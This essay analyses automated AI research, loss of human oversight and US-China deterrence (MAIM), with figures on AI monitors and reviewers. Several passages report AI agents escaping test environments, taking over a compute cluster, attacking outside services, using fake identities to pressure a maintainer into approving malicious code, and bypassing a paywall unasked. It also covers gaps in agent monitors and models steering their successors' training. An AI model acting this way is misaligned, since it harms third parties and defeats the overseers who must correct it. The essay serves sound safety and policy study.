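# Loss of human oversight in automated AI research as a red line that rival states could share

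## What would a shared red line on automated AI research be?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now does an integral part of the research at leading AI companies. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace this automation, according to the think tank IFP.

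Some strategists think that rival powers, above all the United States and China, should treat full automation of AI research as a line that no state may cross. AI systems that design their successors with little human supervision could produce a system that nobody controls, endangering the state that built it as well as everyone else. The idea has attracted some political interest. In one week of November 2026, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs recounts in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

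### The basic terms

AI research can be automated to different degrees. The research group Epoch AI has split it into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Anthropic describes its own work on another Epoch AI scale, where AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. Research becomes fully automated when humans no longer direct or check the steps. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs autonomously designs the next generation. A successor system is a model that earlier models largely designed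 or trained.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement for automated AI research spread across AI agents, automated evaluators, computing infrastructure and some people, in which each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. It does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Even the highly autonomous version might keep some human involvement, so anyone discussing it, and especially anyone who wants to forbid it, has to specify how much remains and where.

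Human oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI project is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The system need not be hostile or conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the usual account of how this could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and a system that behaves well in training may do so for reasons that would lead it to behave differently elsewhere. Whatever the system's goal, having more resources and nobody able to switch it off would probably help it achieve that goal. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could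 copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to unplug it.

IFP reports that in July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The episode was minor compared with a full loss of control, in which nobody could stop the AI systems afterwards. Rendall and colleagues think such an outcome would be too harmful to ignore, though they do not regard it as certain.

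The remaining terms come from the study of conflict. Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. A red line is an act that a state has said or hinted it will answer with force, sabotage or another penalty. The hint can be vague. Hendrycks and Khoja observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that American generals have indicated the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

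A threat works only if it comes with assurance, the promise that a state which complies will not suffer the threatened harm anyway. Suppose Washington threatens to disable Chinese data centres unless Beijing stops automating its AI research. If Beijing expects the attack either way, it gains nothing by stopping and may as well speed up its research.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any superpower would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and would threaten to sabotage projects that it saw as an imminent danger to its survival. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

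The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would disable its rival's project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who disabled the project, because the prospect of losing it is what deters a government.

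An alarmed state carries out the threat in steps, starting with milder interference, signalling what would provoke a harsher response, and escalating if the rival's project continues. Each step sets the rival back and shows how seriously the alarmed state takes the matter. Hendrycks and Khoja pair this escalation with talks to clarify where the lines lie, and with verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing. They want these measures to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

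Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that states are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced a policy. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware at sites that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore see the choice as one between haphazard and organised mutual sabotage.

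It is easier to show that states could sabotage each other's AI research than that they would. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over harmless-looking activity in its data centres. They add that a government might take that risk if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state at all.

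*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 analysis by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not precisely define the "destabilizing AI projects" it refers to. Hendrycks then offered an example, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This is a vaguer trigger than in the nuclear case, where the line is a nuclear attack, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But it does name an activity, and there is a particular case for drawing the line there.

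### Two branches

That claim rests on an argument whose first five steps follow Hendrycks and Khoja closely:

1. A state that fully automates AI research may reach superintelligence before its rivals can catch up.
2. It will then either keep control of the resulting system or lose it.
3. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state.
4. If it loses control, the system endangers every state, including the one that built it.
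5. Every other state therefore has reason to stop the project, however it would turn out.
6. The state running the project has reason to stop itself only because of the danger in premise 4.

Premise 1 depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and the research yields better AI, which speeds up research further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers this loop most likely to become explosive if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities. IFP allows that full automation might instead only sustain the present rate of progress, or that a shortage of data could hold progress back.

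Premise 3 is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They also cite others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments will not risk their survival on such hopes. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This reverses the assurance problem described above, because here the state under threat cannot make a promise that would persuade others to leave it alone.

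The two grounds for fear are easy to confuse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists both as incentives behind MAIM, the risks from advanced AI itself and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. The difference hardly matters to a rival, but it matters a great deal to the state running the project, because that state hopes to gain the advantage.

A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability that the builder loses control, *G* what it gains if it keeps control and dominates, and *L* what each state loses if nobody is in control. Count the situation without any automated research as zero. The builder then expects

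(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is negative only when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). A rival that would lose *D* under domination expects

−(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL*,

which is negative whatever *p* is. So a rival can object without any view on whether AI is controllable. The builder needs a view, and a fairly gloomy one. A government that thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as dominance would be good should hold back only if it puts the risk above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

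Even that calculation overstates the case for restraint, because it assumes that nobody else will automate if the builder does not. A government that expects to lose a race weighs the danger of automating against defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

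Doubts about premise 3 help the case for a common rule. If superintelligence would not bring lasting dominance, *G* shrinks, and the builder should stop at a lower level of risk. Its rivals would also have less to fear from its success, so both sides would be worried about mostly the same thing.

The second branch alone could alarm a state's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state begins a recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Britain and Japan have less reason than China to fear an American government armed with superintelligence, but they have just as much reason to fear a system that the American government cannot stop. Their alarm would come mainly from premise 4, which applies equally to the American government itself.

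### Imposed and shared lines

A shared red line is one that each rival accepts for itself as well as for the other. By contrast, a state observes an imposed red line because somebody else will punish it for crossing.

MAIM does not by itself produce a shared line. In the main case, as MIRI notes, the United States and China each deter the other. But each government might still want to cross the line, and refrain only for as long as it expects sabotage. If one of them could shield its data centres completely, it would cross a line that had merely been imposed on it. It would still hold back if it had accepted the line for itself, because it would fear the system in its own data centre.

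Threats and inspections would still be useful under a shared line, because each government might sincerely accept the rule and still doubt that the other does. But each would have less reason to cheat, and less reason to suspect that a demand to stop was a trick to keep it behind.

The difference also bears on a dispute over whether threatening sabotage is legitimate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. This is hard to settle under the first branch alone, because each power will think its own project is defensive and the other's is a bid for dominance. The second branch offers a way around this disagreement, because a state that demands a halt can then appeal to its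 rival's own interests.

Some proposals already include self-restraint. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND study sorts American options into seven broad strategies, and that in the one labelled "Deterrence" the United States halts its own frontier development above defined thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose an international agreement, with a coalition led by the United States and China, to restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The agreement would rely on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Signing it would not prove that they shared the red line, since a government can sign under pressure and look for a way out.

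### Three conditions

The danger of losing control can sustain a shared line only if both sides believe in it. Each government acts on its own estimate of *p*, whatever the true figure. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If only one of Washington and Beijing took the danger seriously, the line could still exist, but for the other it would only be an imposed line.

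The line must also match the danger, which is that people lose the ability to correct what AI agents build. Governments can forbid only what they can describe and, with luck, observe, such as agents launching training runs without a person's approval. A laboratory could obey that rule by having someone approve every step, even if that person understood none of it. A group of scientists tried to draw a line of this kind in 2024, with human approval as part of the wording. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the feared intelligence explosion. Most of those surveyed, 14 of the 25, ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept a somewhat ambiguous line and sharpen it through talks, but they reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence)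 as too vague a threshold.

A state must also still be able to comply with the red line. Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that an uncontrolled AI would do so. A government that is losing control of its own project may believe a threat and want to comply, but have no means of doing so. The line therefore has to be set at a point where somebody can still stop the work. Abecassis has argued that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. The longer estimate would give rivals time to act, but the builder could use that time to stop only if its staff could still tell what their systems were doing.

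## How does automating AI research weaken human oversight, and how far has this gone?

Staff at an AI laboratory can lose track of their own research without anybody deciding that they should. AI agents produce more than people can read, so the laboratory has other AI systems do part of the reading. The same systems help train their successors and may pass on faults that nobody noticed. A laboratory that requires human checks also works more slowly than one that has dropped them.

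### More work than people can read

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. On paper, that is the labour of a million researchers. They assume only a tenfold speed-up overall, but even that would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

A tenfold speed-up in AI research would disrupt ordinary kinds of supervision. During a month-long safety evaluation, the research would advance as far as it used to in ten months. A board that met quarterly would have two and a half years' worth of progress to discuss at each meeting.

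In a hypothetical laboratory, AI agents make 50,000 changes a day to code, data and experiments, and staff can read 10,000 of them, or 20 per cent. If the agents' output doubles four times while the number of staff stays the same, staff can read only 1.25 per cent of the 800,000 daily changes. The laboratory would need sixteen times as many readers to get back to 20 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how often the fault occurs. If the staff pick changes at random, their chance of reading the one change that contains a particular fault drops from 1 in 5 to 1 in 80. But even when they read only 1.25 per cent of changes, they have about a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 100 separate changes. Reading a small sample can therefore still reveal an agent's bad habits, but it will usually miss something the agent does only once. People who worry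 about loss of control worry a good deal about agents that behave well until a single critical occasion.

### Handing the checking to other AIs

The staff would do better to read the most suspicious changes first, but only another AI system can read 800,000 changes a day to find them. Anthropic already works partly in this way. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes an automated Claude reviewer that looks for defects in proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai site.

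That is a real gain, because very good engineers had let those bugs through. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, and the test used mistakes that people had made. Claude may be worse at catching its own. Two independent readers who each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred. If they both miss the same faults, they will together still miss one in ten, and two copies of a model, or two models with similar training, might well miss the same faults.

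Anthropic also monitors its agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed three measures, including one for oversight of agents. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), states that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. The report also describes a second system that reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

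So a person sees about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That might be enough if the ranking is good, since fifty well-chosen cases could teach the staff more than thousands picked at random. But these figures cover only what the monitors caught, so nobody can tell from them how much the monitors missed.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

AI systems increasingly help train other AI systems, for instance by writing practice examples or grading answers. If a grader slightly prefers confident answers to correct ones, the model it trains will learn to sound confident, and may have the same preference when it grades its successor's answers. If the older model also wrote the laboratory's tests, those tests may not reveal the problem.

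The chance of missing a serious fault grows over several generations of models. If each generation introduces one such fault and checks catch nine out of ten, the chance that at least one has slipped through after ten generations is about 65 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and later models might find faults that earlier ones left behind, which would lower the figure. At the pace of human research, the ten generations would be spread over years of public use, which would expose some of the faults. A fully automated laboratory might build all ten before the public had used any of them.

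Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and fixing it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that nobody can repeatedly rehearse the later stages of an intelligence recursion at full scale without risking the disaster that the rehearsal is meant to prevent. Safety therefore depends heavily on controlling the first step, and they consider present safeguards only partly reliable. They conclude that if people started a full-throttle recursion with today's methods, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". They base this conclusion on judgement rather than a model, but their point about rehearsal seems right if one accepts that the later stages could be dangerous.

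A model might also influence its successors on purpose. Training is the main way people correct a model. If a model chose its behaviour in training based on how the training would change it, the developers would no longer be the only ones deciding what gets corrected. They might notice if the model's written reasoning revealed this, but would be much worse off if it did not.

### The price of human review

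Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why laboratories will be tempted to cut back on checks. If a process has one part that nobody can speed up, that part limits the speed of the whole. Let *h* be the share of research time that goes on human review, and let AI make everything else *s* times faster. The whole process then runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast as before. With *h* at a tenth and *s* at 100, that is about nine times. However fast the agents become, it can never exceed ten. A competitor that started from the same position and cut nine-tenths of its review would go about 53 times as fast as before. The figures are made up, but any laboratory whose agents are much faster than its reviewers has a similar choice.

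Anthropic wrote in June that human review would become the bottleneck if staff could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. A manager who is falling behind a competitor will naturally try to speed up the slowest step, which is now human review.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a whole economy might give up control in this way. Firms that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. People come to need AI to keep up with other people's AI, and gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. Something like this may be starting in AI laboratories. One Anthropic employee said in the June report that they had last written code about five months earlier. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".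 Anthropic chose these remarks, so they do not show how common the experience is, but they suggest that losing touch with the work can feel undramatic.

### How much Anthropic has delegated

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published more about this than its competitors, in its June report and in the September figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It may still be a good measure of how much more code there is to review.

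The company also reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude probably did improve, but reviewers who stop reading closely also make fewer corrections. The success rate does not settle whether improvement explains the decline, because another instance of Claude judged success.

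Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but ran none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic based these figures on some 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages, which it sorted into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude itself investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

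The 26 per cent measures delegation, and as Bodkin and colleagues pointed out, a person can approve such work without understanding it. By the company's own figures, full automation had not arrived by August, but the share of work that people only supervise had grown very quickly in six months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic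 supplied free use of its models. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other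 companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

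A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes it hard to believe that a laboratory could double its speed and still check everything, though this is possible in principle. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if methods alone caused the doubling, they must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first, but the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's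 staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

If that is roughly right, each piece of research now gets about a tenth as much human attention as it used to, unless people spend a larger share of their day on checking. Linking METR's estimate to oversight in this way requires several assumptions that the estimate itself does not.

The assessment also shows how far outsiders can see into a laboratory. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped, partway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR still saw far more than the public did,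 so oversight by an invited inspector is possible. But the inspection depended on Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic decided what everyone else could read, so a foreign government would have to take METR's word for most of the evidence.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing the same week, thought it already had. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, so a company could meet it while supervising its research very well, or lose oversight without meeting it.

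Anthropic had been more reassuring in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

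The February report had similar problems. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In both cases, outside review found weaknesses that the company had missed or played down. But METR published its view of the July models in November, nearly four months later, a delay that at twice the old pace covers more than seven months' worth of progress.

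### Judgement and measurement

People at Anthropic think their remaining advantage over AI is judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tested a small part of this by collecting 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asking various models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Newer models did better than older ones, but because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

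Researchers can still closely supervise an AI that has good judgement about experiments, but overruling it becomes harder to justify. When researchers plainly know better than the model, they lose nothing by overruling it. If the model usually picks the better experiment, overruling it will usually slow the work, and a researcher who has been wrong several times may start approving its proposals with very little scrutiny, even though the approval step formally remains.

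The tests are also reaching their limits. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, near the upper end of what METR's tests could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even close observers have underestimated the pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can misjudge the pace by that much, officials in Washington and Beijing will probably do no better.

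### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents crossed limits that people had set for them. The most serious case described so far, reported by IFP, is the July break-out from OpenAI's internal test environment. METR briefly investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters story on the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

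Bot Mutiny mentions two other cases involving Anthropic's models. During a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real person, who maintained a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. In the other case, Claude got round a paywall without being asked, to fetch vote counts from the state of Georgia while working on an internal statistics project. Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voter records.

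These were failures of containment, and there is no evidence that they happened because staff had too much to read. They matter here because developers expect to have the most control over a model in a test environment. If agents can leave it, the developers' plans for watching and correcting them are less reliable than they look. In 2026 the laboratories sometimes failed to prevent what their agents did, but in the known cases people found out afterwards and could still intervene. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for some days in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Other cases may have gone unnoticed.

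In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, though METR has not verified this. This is some of the most direct evidence on oversight from 2026, because the testers were trying to defeat the monitoring. It does not show that any agent had exploited the vulnerabilities, only that a leading laboratory had been relying on a flawed automated monitor before outsiders tested it.

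### Would bottlenecks protect oversight?

The scarcity of chips does not by itself refute the tenfold speed-up in AI research that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Many people doubt that research can speed up that much, partly because it needs experiments, and experiments need chips. But suppose a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers adds the equivalent of a million more, giving it about a thousand times as much labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the laboratory makes discoveries only about 32 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up allows for an even tighter bottleneck than that.

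Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double useful output. An eightfold rise would then mean either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the extra code is worth less, for instance because people are trying more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

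Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic faces a bottleneck. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Scarce chips would make large experiments easier to oversee. A laboratory could run only so many, so people could examine each one before it starts, even if they no longer read all the code. Small changes would be harder to oversee this way. Anthropic says that carrying out research now takes almost no human time, although it still takes computing power, and a change to the training code that needs little computing power can have large effects.

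Diminishing returns are the other main reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues refer readers to Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), and they name David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the strongest pieces on the sceptical side. Thorstad argues, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Let *r* be the number of times AI capability doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles, and let better AI do proportionally more research. Each doubling of capability then takes

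2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and progress runs away. If *r* is one half, each takes twice as long, and the explosion fizzles out unless something else, such as more chips, keeps it going.

So Thorstad's objection could defeat the prediction of an explosion, but it is much less reassuring about oversight. When ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more work for each step forward, and AI agents will do most of that extra work. Cotra's calculation already includes this effect, since about ten times the labour yields only twice the progress. People would have more time before superintelligence arrived, but also more to read for every advance. In the review example, the 1.25 per cent figure would be the same whether the 800,000 daily changes were brilliant or mostly useless.

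Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, and none of the trends it measures had begun to slow by June. A stall would help people catch up on reading what the agents produce, provided that the agents' output also levelled off.

### Can AI help people keep up?

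AI might also make people better at oversight. It can summarise long records, explain unfamiliar code and point to what looks wrong. It can do safety research too. In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a group of Claude agents that worked on an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were measured on how much they could narrow the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power.

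The result is encouraging and addresses the right problem, since people supervising far more capable AI would be the weaker party. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. AI agents perform best when someone can score their answers, whereas much of oversight consists of deciding whether to trust a result when there is no known answer to check it against.

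Suppose the laboratory with 800,000 changes a day uses an AI screener to choose 10,000 for its staff to read, and those contain 90 per cent of the serious faults. The staff would then see far more of the serious faults than they did when they read a random 20 per cent of all changes. If the screener had the same blind spots as the agents, however, the staff might see hardly any and could go on believing that all was well. They can test the screener by planting faults and counting how many it passes to them. This requires people who know the work well enough to invent convincing faults, and a laboratory willing to wait for the results.

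## Could the loss of human understanding itself mark the line?

A laboratory can test its AI reviewers only while some of its staff know the work well enough to notice when they fail. One possible red line would require a state to stop automating AI research once its people no longer understood what the AI was doing. Chinese and Western scientists came close to proposing this in 2024, but they wrote about human approval rather than understanding.

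### The Beijing statement

On 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the gravest risks from AI. Signatories of the resulting statement included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

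IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. The first is that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting. At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They mentioned loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

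Approval was a reasonable test in 2024, when AI could do little research without people, but it has become easy to pass. A researcher who types a one-line request and later clicks to accept the result has arguably both assisted and approved. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how little approval can involve, even in military targeting. Officers using AI to select targets approved some of its outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking one demographic detail, without examining how the system had classified anyone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Bodkin and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can honour the Beijing statement only if its staff understand what they approve.

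The fifth red line in the statement comes closer to prohibiting a loss of human understanding. It forbids AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines. But it covers only misunderstandings that an AI causes, so staff who misunderstand their own system because they have no time to read its work would not be in breach.

### Four minimum safeguards

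Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to fill the gap a year later. They work at institutions in China and the West, including Fudan and Tsinghua universities, Shanghai AI Lab and Redwood Research, and they wrote the paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They noted that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and recommended four safeguards:

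1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems and how they establish that the systems are safe, even as AI takes over the work.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
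4. They should protect their critical software well enough that neither people nor AI systems can steal it.

The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If Anthropic's staff are roughly right that AI multiplies their work twelvefold, the company has passed that point. The other two should be ready before AI can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power leading developers use for training.

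Under the first safeguard, developers should do more than keep good records. They should "fully understand" the facts about how they build their models, and should not rely on AI to judge the evidence for safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. But Clymer and colleagues do not explain how anyone would test for full understanding, and they call their thresholds communication tools, "not triggers for action". Since a red line is meant to trigger action, governments would have to decide what understanding consists of and who should check it before they could use the first safeguard as a red line.

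### Four meanings of understanding

Understanding an AI-built successor could mean knowing what the AI changed, knowing why the changes work, predicting how the successor will behave, or being able to undo the changes.

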